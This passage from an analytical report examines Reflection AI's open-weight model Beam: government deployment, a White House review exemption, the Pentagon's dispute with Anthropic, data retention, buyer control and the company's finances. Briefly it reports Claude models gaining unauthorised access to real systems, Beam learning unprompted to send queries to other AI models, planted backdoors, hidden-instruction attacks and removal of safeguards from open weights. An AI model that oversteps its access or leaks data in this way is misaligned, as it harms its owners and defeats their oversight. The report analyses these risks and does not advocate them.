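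Laskin makes a stronger claim, telling Axios that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model" because scientists need to take it apart, as engineers would a rocket. The department evidently disagrees, since it also works with OpenAI and Google. Having the weights lets scientists retrain a model and study its internal workings, but plenty of research only requires a model that gives good answers. Beam is probably weaker at that than the leading closed model, since most open models scored far below it on the scientific benchmark described earlier.

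### What would still have to happen?

The agency would first need an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts the risk of running a particular system on a particular network. That system includes Beam, the servers, the serving software, the search index, the user accounts and the logs. Breaking Defense reported in May that all eight companies' AI was "now approved" for IL6 and IL7, but Reflection hadn't yet released Beam, so it can't have had this authorisation. If the agency runs Beam in a cloud service that already has the right rating, it can rely on the cloud company's approval for the machines and only needs authorisation for what it adds. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which are also on the May list, sell such services.

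An agency then has to test how often Beam gets the agency's own tasks wrong and whether instructions hidden in a captured document could make Beam misbehave. The agency also has to look for behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only in rare circumstances. Holding the weights helps, but nobody has a method that reliably finds such behaviour in a model of Beam's size. The agency would have to repeat at least some of these tests after each round of post-training.

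The hardware costs more than it would for an ordinary company, because a classified network can't share servers with a less secret one. If the War Department wanted Beam at both IL6 and IL7, with a spare server at each, it would need four servers. That would cost $60,000 a month, at the $15,000 per server assumed earlier for hardware, power and upkeep. It couldn't use the servers for other networks' work when they were idle. The national laboratories already have some of the world's largest supercomputers, but Frontier at Oak Ridge uses AMD chips and Aurora at Argonne uses Intel chips. Reflection trained Beam on Nvidia chips, so engineers would have to get it running well on the others.

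Staff may be the hardest part to find, because people who customise a model on secret material need security clearances, which can take many months. A model trained on secret reports might reproduce their contents, so the agency would have to treat the new weights as secret too, and Reflection's uncleared engineers could not inspect the model they were supposed to support. Reflection has only about 230 employees, so it will have to either get many of them cleared or leave the work and most of the fees to contractors who already have clearances.

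Beam is stronger at agent work than at chat, but agencies may also lack the software connections it needs for that work. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API access and that users couldn't build agents there or connect it to an inbox. The department had said in May that its staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal, so the department and the official evidently mean different things by "agents".

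### The exemption from pre-release review

In August 2026, the White House exempted the makers of American open-weight models from its security reviews of new AI models. The reviews follow from an executive order that President Trump signed in June. They are voluntary even for the closed models they cover, so without the exemption the government would have asked Reflection to take part but not legally required it to.

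The White House has not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders know about it only from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. A developer can hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies then examine it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who accesses it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, adds that the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. The exact threshold is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

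The framework leaves out open models and includes a statement that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Ramkumar describes this as an exemption for American companies' models, while Axios's sources spoke of open models in general. The difference matters little in practice, because Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for an American review. A source told Axios that whether Washington should limit the use of Chinese models is a separate dispute about access and government purchasing (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That dispute may matter more to Reflection, since a ban on Chinese models for government contractors would lead many of them to seek an American one.

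FutureSearch seems to overstate the exemption's importance to Beam when it counts it as removing an obstacle to the model's release. Ramkumar reports that even SpaceX and Meta might fall outside the reviews because their models were not advanced enough, and Beam is far behind the leading models. The exemption could matter more for later models. Reflection reportedly plans a larger one for early 2027, and a month's delay is a real disadvantage in a market where a new open model often takes the lead every month or two.

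Much of the case for the exemption comes from outside the government. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open models after the recent alarm over Chinese ones. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different life cycles and security properties, so putting both through the same check would create paperwork without protecting people equally. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues more broadly for openness, on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. These are decent reasons to allow open models, but they don't explain why the government shouldn't test a very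 capable one before it comes out.

The main reason to test an open model before release is that nobody can recall it afterwards. If officials find that a closed model is dangerously good at hacking, its maker can block certain requests or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open model, its maker can do neither, and users can train away its safeguards. So a review before release seems more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

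Defenders of the exemption can reply that open models currently lag closed ones by about three months, so the government will already have examined a closed model with the same hacking ability before an open one reaches it. That gives officials some warning that the ability exists, but they can't learn from testing the closed model what will happen when anyone can use that ability without supervision. The exemption therefore looks harmless for a model like Beam, which added little to what people could already download, but it is much harder to defend for an open model that leads the field.

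Smaller companies complain instead that they don't know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the text published. But Fortune (2026) notes that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

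The government can test an open model after its release without asking anyone. The National Security Agency, which has a key role in the voluntary programme, wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), and it can download Beam. An official review before release might have helped agencies that are considering Beam for secret data, because they could have started from its results. The exemption doesn't excuse these agencies from any of the checks they need before installing Beam.

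The exemption is not secure either. Officials told companies at the August preview that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. The White House could extend the framework without Congress's approval because it is the administration's own voluntary scheme. Reflection would then have to decide whether to offer its next model for review. Executives told Ramkumar that a company would be taking a risk if it refused, particularly if someone later found a safety problem.

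## How much control does a buyer gain over a closed API?

A company or agency that downloads Beam gains almost complete control over its own copy, but much less over the chips needed to run it, later versions, and the model's behavior in untested situations. Closed suppliers have also reduced this advantage during 2026, mainly by letting customers keep more of their data to themselves.

When Reflection unveiled Beam, Laskin said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," according to Constantin. Reflection markets this idea as "controllable AI", meaning that a buyer who holds the weights decides where the model runs, what it learns and when it changes.

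Laskin's claim holds in practice for most buyers, though it is a little too strong if taken literally. Few companies can afford to train a large model, and the leading closed developers don't normally hand over weights that customers can alter. But a company can own a model that it trained itself, as Bloomberg did, and a closed developer could in principle sell a private copy of its weights. Every rival can also download the same open weights, so a bank can keep only its customised version to itself, which the Apache licence allows.

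TBPN Digest (2025) summarises an October 2025 interview in which Laskin described two groups of likely customers. Some find closed models good enough but far too expensive. Others have unusual private data that closed models were never trained on and handle badly. He offered both groups control over cost and capability.

Buyers that avoid Chinese models had few good open models to choose from in October 2025. They can now download Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open as well as Beam, and get much the same control from any of them. Control is therefore a reason to choose an open model, but it doesn't favor Beam in particular.

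### Which powers does the buyer get?

The table compares four ways of using a model. Nobody runs a factory of the last kind yet, so its entries are inferred from the Korean plan.

| Power | Closed API | Closed model in a private cloud | Downloaded Beam | Factory run by Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where data goes | To the maker's servers, often for up to 30 days | Usually stays with the cloud company | Stays on the buyer's machines, unless staff or the model send it out | To a site that Reflection operates |
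| Where the model runs | Maker decides, sometimes with a choice of region | In a data centre the cloud company offers | Anywhere with suitable chips | At the factory |
| Which version stays in use | Maker decides | Maker and cloud company decide | Buyer decides | Contract decides |
| What it is trained to do | Maker decides, with some fine-tuning by customers | Much the same as a closed API | Buyer decides | Buyer decides, perhaps with Reflection doing the work |
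| Who can inspect it | Outsiders see only its answers | Outsiders see only its answers | Anyone can study the weights, but not all the training data | Same as downloaded Beam |
| Who can cut it off | Maker | Maker or cloud company | Nobody can take back the copy, but a landlord can switch off rented machines | Reflection or the site's owner |

Using a closed model in a private cloud can give a buyer almost as much control over where its data goes as downloading Beam. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the logs Anthropic requires for its newest models stay with Amazon or Google, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

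The buyer gains more control over what the model will do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this after hearing about it. With an open model, the agency's engineers could have changed the behaviour without asking anyone.

OpenAI does let customers fine-tune some of its models, but its promise to keep no customer data doesn't cover fine-tuning jobs. It stores the data for those jobs until the customer deletes it. The trading firm from earlier could send OpenAI questions without leaving a copy behind, but OpenAI would store the 3,000 notes the firm wanted to train on.

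Closed suppliers also decide how long a service lasts. OpenAI shut its video-generation API on 24 September 2026, so any company that had built a product on it had to find a replacement. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of Beam. If the copy runs on rented machines and their owner switches them off, the buyer can move it to other machines, which should be much quicker than rebuilding the system around a different model.

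A tenant of a factory run by Reflection should insist on a contractual right to take its customised weights, training examples and tests with it when it leaves. Without that right, it would still have the original Beam, which is free, but might lose all the work it had paid for.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute that led the War Department to remove Claude from its classified systems helps show how much influence a closed supplier keeps. Most of the facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

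American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the War Department wanted to add it to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

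On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

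Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court also found that the designation under one of the laws was arbitrary and exceeded Hegseth's authority. It agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

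The government's written justification had relied on the idea that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after installation. By August the government had backed away from that, and the court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude or technically enforce its two restrictions, which were only contract terms. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

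Thayer (2026) defends the designation for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander planning an operation does need to know that a tool will be available. But a restriction both sides agreed to in advance is at least predictable, and Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

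On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on the second law. By two votes to one, it found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion concerned the risk of continuing to build Claude into the department's systems (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). This may be consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic had no secret access, because a supplier that can't access an installed model still decides how to train the next one.

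Press Rundown adds that the September ruling keeps in place limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the war secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

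### Would open weights have prevented it?

The dispute over permitted uses would have been very unlikely with a downloaded model like Beam, because the Apache licence doesn't restrict how it is used and the department would have had no restrictions to negotiate away. People who share Anthropic's worries will see this as a drawback, because Reflection can't use the licence to stop Beam from being used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

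But the department already had much of the independence Laskin promises. It was running a closed model that its maker couldn't monitor or switch off, and the government itself ended the arrangement. So the case is weaker evidence for open weights than it first appears. It mostly shows that a supplier can influence a customer through its contract and training choices, even without access to the installed model.

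Open weights remove the contract terms of a closed API and let a buyer change the training. But a buyer that runs Beam as released still depends on Reflection's training choices, as the department depended on Anthropic's. It also depends on Reflection for the next version, unless it switches to another developer's model.

Holding the weights also doesn't protect a buyer from its own government. If the US government declared Reflection a supply-chain risk, an American contractor would still have its copy of Beam but might have to stop using it in Pentagon work.

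A foreign buyer would benefit more. If Washington told Reflection to stop serving customers in some country, a ministry there with its own copy of the model and its own machines could keep using it, while a customer using a site run by Reflection might lose service. The Pentagon case makes this worry somewhat more realistic because it shows how quickly the US government can turn against an American AI company.

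### The dispute over stored data

Most companies have a more immediate concern about what a closed supplier does with their prompts. Many large customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the supplier deletes each prompt and answer after processing it. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days from anyone using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode customers' existing agreements.

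Anthropic says some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, someone planning a crime might ask a series of questions that each look harmless, or try hundreds of versions of one forbidden request. Automated systems search the stored data for such patterns. Anthropic's staff can't read the data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at conversations the systems have flagged, and a log records each time they do.

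Those rules are fairly strict, but Anthropic can still end up storing a lot of text. If the trading firm asked 20,000 questions a month with 20,000 tokens of background each, Anthropic would hold about 400 million tokens at any time, mostly from the firm's confidential notes. That is about nine times the length of the whole archive, because the same notes would be sent repeatedly.

An adviser told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned companies that AI developers could absorb their know-how. Both companies sell products that benefit from this fear. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data without permission.

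The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported in September that several large companies had cut back their use of the new models or demanded new guarantees. 李, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, gives the details:

- Palantir stopped offering Fable to its customers and demanded a promise of zero retention that Anthropic could not later revoke.
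- Nvidia used Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and its own Nemotron models for monitoring its supply chain.
- The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton banned Fable from work on its proprietary cybersecurity software.
- A large American utility dropped plans to test Fable on its core power systems but kept using Anthropic's products in finance and personnel.
- The arms maker Northrop Grumman has long run open models on servers with no internet connection, and it also runs some outside suppliers' models on its own servers.

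Most of these companies sorted their work by sensitivity and kept using closed models for at least some of it. Even Palantir, which made the toughest demands, adopted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once it was available to them with zero retention. If other companies do the same, Beam is competing for the most sensitive part of their work, which may be valuable but is much smaller than the whole.

### What closed suppliers offer instead

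Anthropic responded with a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software still searches the data for misuse, but warnings go to the customer's staff and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the design, which the company developed with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases from autumn 2026 and doesn't charge for it.

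OpenAI made a competing offer on 19 August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that approved business customers can use its most advanced models without OpenAI keeping their prompts or answers. A new monitoring system checks for misuse across many requests and reports to OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem it finds.

OpenAI also lets eligible customers choose where it stores their data, from ten regions that include South Korea. But it processes data locally in only three of those regions: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A Korean hospital's records could therefore be stored in Korea but processed abroad. For newer models, OpenAI charges 10% more for this regional service.

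These offers would satisfy many buyers, especially those that want a stronger model than Beam. Their main weakness is that the supplier can change them. OpenAI requires approval for zero retention and may exclude particular models for particular customers, with written notice. Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until its new system is ready, but *Covered Models* says Anthropic may modify or withdraw the arrangement.

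Laskin's argument is strongest here because a company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't need the irrevocable promise that Palantir wanted. A buyer that can tolerate some risk of a change in terms will often do better with a closed model, but one that would break the law or lose its whole business if its data leaked has good reason to prefer weights it holds.

### What the buyer still depends on

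The 8-bit version of Beam takes up 501 GB, so a company with a one-gigabit internet connection could download it in a little over an hour. Obtaining the chips needed to run it could take far longer. In countries where American law requires a licence for advanced chips, the buyer may have to wait for the US government's approval or rent machines abroad and give up part of the control it wanted.

The buyer also takes over work that a closed supplier would do, such as fixing security holes in the serving software and keeping the system running at night. "You're trading control for responsibility, right?" Rob Gregory, information-security chief at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini. A firm with only one or two engineers who understand its system may depend on them instead of on a supplier.

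A buyer depends on Reflection for better versions of Beam. The Apache licence covers the weights already released, so Reflection can't withdraw them, but it could keep its next model closed or attach stricter terms. A buyer could then move to another open model and repeat its training there.

Open weights also don't let a buyer fully inspect how a model was trained. Turing Post notes that Reflection released tools for running and customising Beam but not its complete pretraining data or training pipeline. A publisher, for example, can't check whether its books were in the training data.

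### Control over a model and good behaviour by it

Owners have control when they can choose a model's weights, decide what it may connect to and switch it off. A model is reliable when it does what its owner wants, including in situations nobody tested. Either is possible without the other, so a bank can have complete control of a model that is unreliable.

During training, for example, Beam got better at browsing the web even though Reflection had given it no browsing tasks, according to Constantin. When it had web access, it also learned by itself to put questions to other AI models. This could be a serious problem for a buyer that chose Beam for confidentiality. If the trading firm let its assistant use the internet freely, Beam might paste a secret note into another company's chatbot to get help with it. To prevent this, the firm would have to anticipate the risk and block outgoing connections.

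Testing can't remove this kind of risk entirely. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 600 cases would miss it about 94% of the time, yet a firm running 20,000 tasks a month would see about two such mistakes in that time. Keeping the same version helps because earlier test results still apply, but any undiscovered faults also remain.

A supplier's control doesn't guarantee that a model behaves well either. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. But a closed supplier can correct its model for all customers at once, including those that never noticed a problem, whereas with Beam each owner has to find out about the problem and install a fix.

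### Are open weights safer or more dangerous?

Reflection argues in its mission statement, which Forlini quotes, that openness makes AI safer because "more researchers can identify vulnerabilities" and improve the safeguards. This is partly right. Outside researchers can run as many tests on Beam as they can afford, study its internal workings and publish what they find without Reflection's permission. The developer of a closed model can limit what outsiders test and close the accounts of those who break its rules.

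Open weights are harder to inspect and fix than ordinary open-source software. A programmer can read the code, find a mistake and correct it. Beam's weights are 501 billion numbers, and researchers still understand only a small part of what such numbers do. Even when they find a flaw, fixing it usually takes more training, and the fix doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

Critics of open weights worry more about deliberate misuse. The developer can't recall a released model or stop users from removing its safeguards. It also can't watch for misuse, because only the user sees what a downloaded model does. Monitoring matters more if OpenAI and Anthropic are right that the most serious misuse only shows up across many requests. Buyers face a related problem, because a criminal who wants to trick a bank's Beam assistant can download the same model and practise on it in private.

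These objections matter less for Beam, which gave criminals little they couldn't already download. They will become much more serious if Reflection achieves its stated goal of building one of the most capable models in the world.

### How has Reflection tested Beam's safety?

When Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October, it was still doing final evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. It released the weights 11 days later. Reflection AI's job notice *Member of Technical Staff* describes a safety lead who must confirm that each model meets the company's risk thresholds before release. The process is sensible, but Reflection sets the thresholds itself and has a strong commercial interest in releasing on time.

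The most useful test of an open model uses a copy whose safeguards someone has tried to remove. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its open models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even a version of the larger model trained to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Buyers and governments should ask Reflection for the same kind of test result, because tests of the original Beam can't show what an altered copy would do.

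Standard safety tests can also miss unsafe material in a model's reasoning. The cloud company Ubicloud compared leading open models with Claude Opus 4.8, though it didn't test Beam. Some models wrote secret or forbidden material in their reasoning before giving a safe answer, and standard tests counted this as a pass. In the trading firm, an assistant might refuse to discuss a pending takeover but name the target in its reasoning, which a trader could read in the logs. Ubicloud recommends filtering inputs and outputs with separate software. It sells cloud services, but the advice seems sound for any company running its own model.

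### Who answers for a customised model?

The Apache licence provides Beam without warranty and disclaims Reflection's liability for damage, as far as the law allows. A company that downloads, trains and deploys the model will therefore have to deal with most failures itself. Its customers and regulators will go to the company first, even though Reflection made the original model.

Renting a closed model can reduce this responsibility but doesn't remove it. By early 2024, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had offered business customers some protection against copyright claims over their models' output. The customer still answers for how it uses the model. For instance, OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules.

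Customising a model makes it harder to say who caused a failure. Suppose a bank trains Beam on its old loan files, and it starts recommending refusals for applicants from one district. The bank and Reflection may disagree over whether the model or the files are to blame. Because the bank has both the original and customised versions, it can run the same 1,000 applications through each. If the original wrongly recommends refusal in 20 cases and the customised version in 120, the bank's training probably caused most of the problem. If both do so in 120 cases, the fault was probably already in Beam, but the bank can't trace it further without seeing Beam's training data.

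A customer can run this comparison only if it has kept the original weights, its training files and a record of each change. It should also run the safeguard tests released with Beam before deploying a new version.

A buyer that wants Reflection to share the responsibility will need a support contract. The contract should state who investigates a failure, how soon they must start, and whether Reflection has to supply a corrected Beam if the fault lies in the original. It should also specify who pays to repeat the customisation on the new weights.

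## Can Reflection pay for this and stay independent?

A support contract is useful only while the supplier can pay the engineers who know the model. Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion and signed computing contracts worth up to $7.3 billion, but hasn't disclosed any revenue. On rough assumptions, it can pay its bills until late 2027 or early 2028. To keep training large models after that, it would need new investors, much higher sales than seems likely, or an owner with more money. Nvidia discussed becoming that owner in October 2026, but neither company had announced a deal by early December.

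### Making money from a free model

TBPN Digest compares Reflection's plan to the business of Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux. Reflection would give away the model and charge large organisations for what they need to use it, such as testing, customisation and software for running agents.

The comparison with Red Hat makes Reflection's position look slightly better than it is. Many companies and volunteers write Linux, so Red Hat pays for only part of the work. Reflection pays for all of Beam's training, and any other firm can then sell support for Beam without sharing that cost.

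| Source of income | What Reflection has confirmed | Is anyone paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Software licences | Launched Asimov in July 2025 | Customers bought annual licences, according to Sacra; current sales unknown |
| Engineering and custom models | Offers both to companies and governments | No priced contract is public |
| Hosting Beam | Runs a hosted version | No, it is a free beta |
| Support and operation | Includes "operational infrastructure" in its AI factory | No priced contract is public |
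| Computing power | Plans to equip and run the Korean site | No, the site doesn't exist yet |
| Fees from other hosts of Beam | None, since Apache 2.0 doesn't require any | No |

Asimov is the only one of these with a reported price. FutureSearch, drawing on Sacra's research, puts the price at roughly $15,000 to $25,000 per user per year. But when Turing Post tried to sign up in March 2026, it found a waitlist that nobody could join. Antonoglou told the publication that Reflection was focusing on building models and that "applications will follow".

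Engineering work could bring in money soonest, because customers need help now and will pay by the project. But the number of engineers limits how much it can bring in. If Reflection assigned 100 of its 230 employees to customers and each brought in $500,000 a year, it would earn $50 million, enough to pay for about nine days of its contracted computing.

Hosting can grow faster than engineering because the same machines serve many customers. But other companies also host Beam, and they can charge just enough to cover their machines and staff. Reflection will have to charge more than they do if it also wants to cover some of the cost of training.

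A stricter licence, like Meta's, would let Reflection charge larger companies that resell access. Reflection didn't use one for Beam but could for a later model. It could also sell the training data and software it has kept private.

### What it has raised

| Date | Amount | Value of the company | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $130 million, in two rounds | About $545 million | Sequoia, CRV, Lightspeed |
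| October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | Nvidia ($800 million) and others |
| March or April 2026 | About $2.5 billion | $25 billion before the new money | JPMorgan, reportedly as lead investor |

The 2026 investors valued Reflection at $25 billion before their investment and $27.5 billion after it, and received about 9% of the company.

Accounts differ on whether that round had closed by summer. Reflection's website lists a CNBC item from 23 April in which Laskin confirms that it had, but in July The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) still described the company as in talks to raise the money. The round probably did close, since Laskin should know. If it didn't, Reflection has raised less than half the total given in most accounts.

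Open Source For You's *Nvidia Backs Reflection AI With $800M In Pursuit Of Open-Weight AI* reports that Nvidia invested its full $800 million in the October 2025 round. If the $8 billion valuation included the new money, as Turing Post reports, Nvidia bought 10% of the company. The 2026 round would have reduced that share to about 9%, worth $2.5 billion on paper.

### What the computers cost

Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029 for Nvidia GB300 chips and other hardware at the Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. Over the full term:

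42 months × $150 million = $6.3 billion

The July agreement with Nebius adds more than $1 billion, also through 2029. Spread evenly over the same 42 months, that is about $24 million a month. Together, the two contracts cost roughly $174 million a month, or $2.1 billion a year. Their total cost is $2.7 billion more than Reflection has raised since its founding.

Reflection doesn't publish its cash balance, so any estimate of how long its money will last needs assumptions. The table adds $20 million a month for staff and everything else, which would be about $1 million per employee per year. It includes no revenue or new investment.

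| Cash on 1 July 2026 | Money lasts until about |
|---|---|
| $4.6 billion (everything raised, with nothing spent) | June 2028 |
| $4 billion | March 2028 |
| $3 billion | October 2027 |
| $2.1 billion (if the 2026 round never closed) | May 2027 |

The first row is impossible, since Reflection had been paying staff and training models for two years. The middle rows seem more realistic, but even they may be optimistic because Reflection also rents ordinary processors from Amazon and Google for reinforcement learning.

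The SpaceX contract is less of a burden than its full price suggests. After the first three months, either company can end it with 90 days' notice, so Reflection initially committed to about six months, or $900 million. If it gave notice today, it would owe about $450 million more. If Reflection had $3 billion in July and leaves SpaceX in March 2027, it could pay its staff and Nebius until late 2029.

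Without SpaceX, Reflection could still support and customise Beam, but it would struggle to train a much better successor. At the $5 per chip per hour assumed earlier, $150 million a month is enough to rent about 41,000 chips, while the Nebius payments cover about 6,500. Reflection used 10,500 chips just for Beam's reinforcement learning.

SpaceX can also use the exit clause. It develops its own models, the Grok series, so Reflection is renting from a competitor. Demand for AI chips is rising faster than new data centres can open, so SpaceX could probably find another tenant. Three months would be very little time for Reflection to find 41,000 chips elsewhere.

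The American start-up Poolside, which also made an open model for coding, had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GB300 chips. It failed, lost the cluster and stopped trying to build frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Poolside told its investors that it could have built a model to rival frontier models with 10,000 to 20,000 chips, but that matching the next year's frontier models would take a cluster far more than ten times larger.

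Poolside was explaining its own retreat, so it had a reason to make the race look unwinnable. But if Poolside is even roughly right, Reflection's current contracts would not pay for a frontier model in 2027. Reflection might still do well with a mid-sized model, since it claims to get more from less computing. Its investors, though, valued the company at $27.5 billion and were presumably hoping for more.

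### How much might it earn?

FutureSearch forecasts that Reflection's annualised revenue will be $60 million at the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million. Annualised revenue is normally one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so the central estimate means about $5 million in December 2027.

This is one forecaster's judgement, made without access to Reflection's accounts. The same forecaster has been too pessimistic about Reflection before, expecting its flagship model in January 2027, three months after Beam actually arrived. After mid-November, it raised its central revenue estimate from $60 million to $75 million and the top of its range to $500 million. The range matters more than the change in the central estimate.

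| Forecast | Annualised revenue | Revenue per month | Share of the computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end, both versions | $5 million | $0.4 million | 0.2% |
| First central estimate | $60 million | $5 million | 3% |
| Later central estimate | $75 million | $6.3 million | 4% |
| High end, first version | $380 million | $32 million | 18% |
| High end, later version | $500 million | $42 million | 24% |

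The later forecast starts with Asimov. If 100 companies each bought 30 seats at $20,000, Reflection would earn $60 million a year. To cover its computing costs through Asimov, it would need to sell about 104,000 seats. FutureSearch expects Reflection to earn little by charging for access to Beam, which scores only 17.7 on Artificial Analysis's new index. It cites surveys in which all the leading models from outside the frontier labs together account for less than 5% of customers' API spending.

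Reflection's main hope of higher revenue is government deals and projects like the Korean data centre. One such deal could add more than $100 million a year, but much of that might go to suppliers. If a ministry paid $100 million for a complete system and $85 million went on chips and power, Reflection would report $100 million in revenue and have $15 million left for its engineers. Subletting spare SpaceX capacity would also raise revenue but might not make a profit.

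Forecasts of the sovereign AI market are of limited help in judging whether Reflection can pay for its computing. Turing Post cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that sovereignty requirements could shape $500 billion to $600 billion of AI spending by 2030. About 0.4% of that would cover Reflection's computing costs. But the estimate includes chips, cloud services and applications, and Turing Post expects most of the money to go first to infrastructure, where Reflection is mainly a customer.

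Antonoglou points to Chinese labs as proof that a company can publish its models and still succeed commercially. Turing Post answers that these labs have advantages Reflection lacks, including large domestic platforms, stronger government support and easier access to the stock market. MiniMax, for example, has already sold shares to the public.

So Reflection's investors are mostly betting that a later model will be good enough to attract many more customers. Antonoglou seemed to accept this in March, when he said of weaker open models, "People don't use something that's not as powerful. Why would they?" That is in tension with his argument in October that most work doesn't need the best model. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of having the top-scoring open model at any point before 2028.

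### Who else sells this?

| Supplier | What it supplies | Where it stands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Open-weight and commercial models that customers can run themselves | About $312 million in annualised revenue two and a half years in | FutureSearch |
| Cohere (Canada) | Business models, including private installations | Annualised revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars | FutureSearch |
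| Thinking Machines | The open model Inkling and the training platform Tinker | Inkling 2 Small, which scores 30.6 on the new index, due for open release soon | FutureSearch |
| Nvidia | Free Nemotron models, along with chips to run them | Naver and Palantir build on Nemotron; a trillion-parameter open model is in development | The Next Web |
| OpenAI | Closed models, including for government networks | ChatGPT on the US military's GenAI.mil portal since August | Tucker |
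| Anthropic | Closed models and agents | Claude Code alone passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by March | Turing Post |
| Fireworks AI | Training and hosting of other developers' open models | Customers include Harvey and Vercel | Fireworks AI |

Mistral is the most encouraging precedent for Reflection because it shows that companies and governments will pay a developer of open models for help with them. Reflection was two and a half years old in September 2026, a month before it released its first model. Yet its investors value it at $27.5 billion, more than the $24 billion valuation of Mistral in a report cited by FutureSearch.

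Nvidia is a harder competitor because it doesn't need to earn anything from Nemotron. If a bank buys Nvidia servers because of a free model, Nvidia makes its money on the servers. Reflection has no comparable product to sell alongside Beam.

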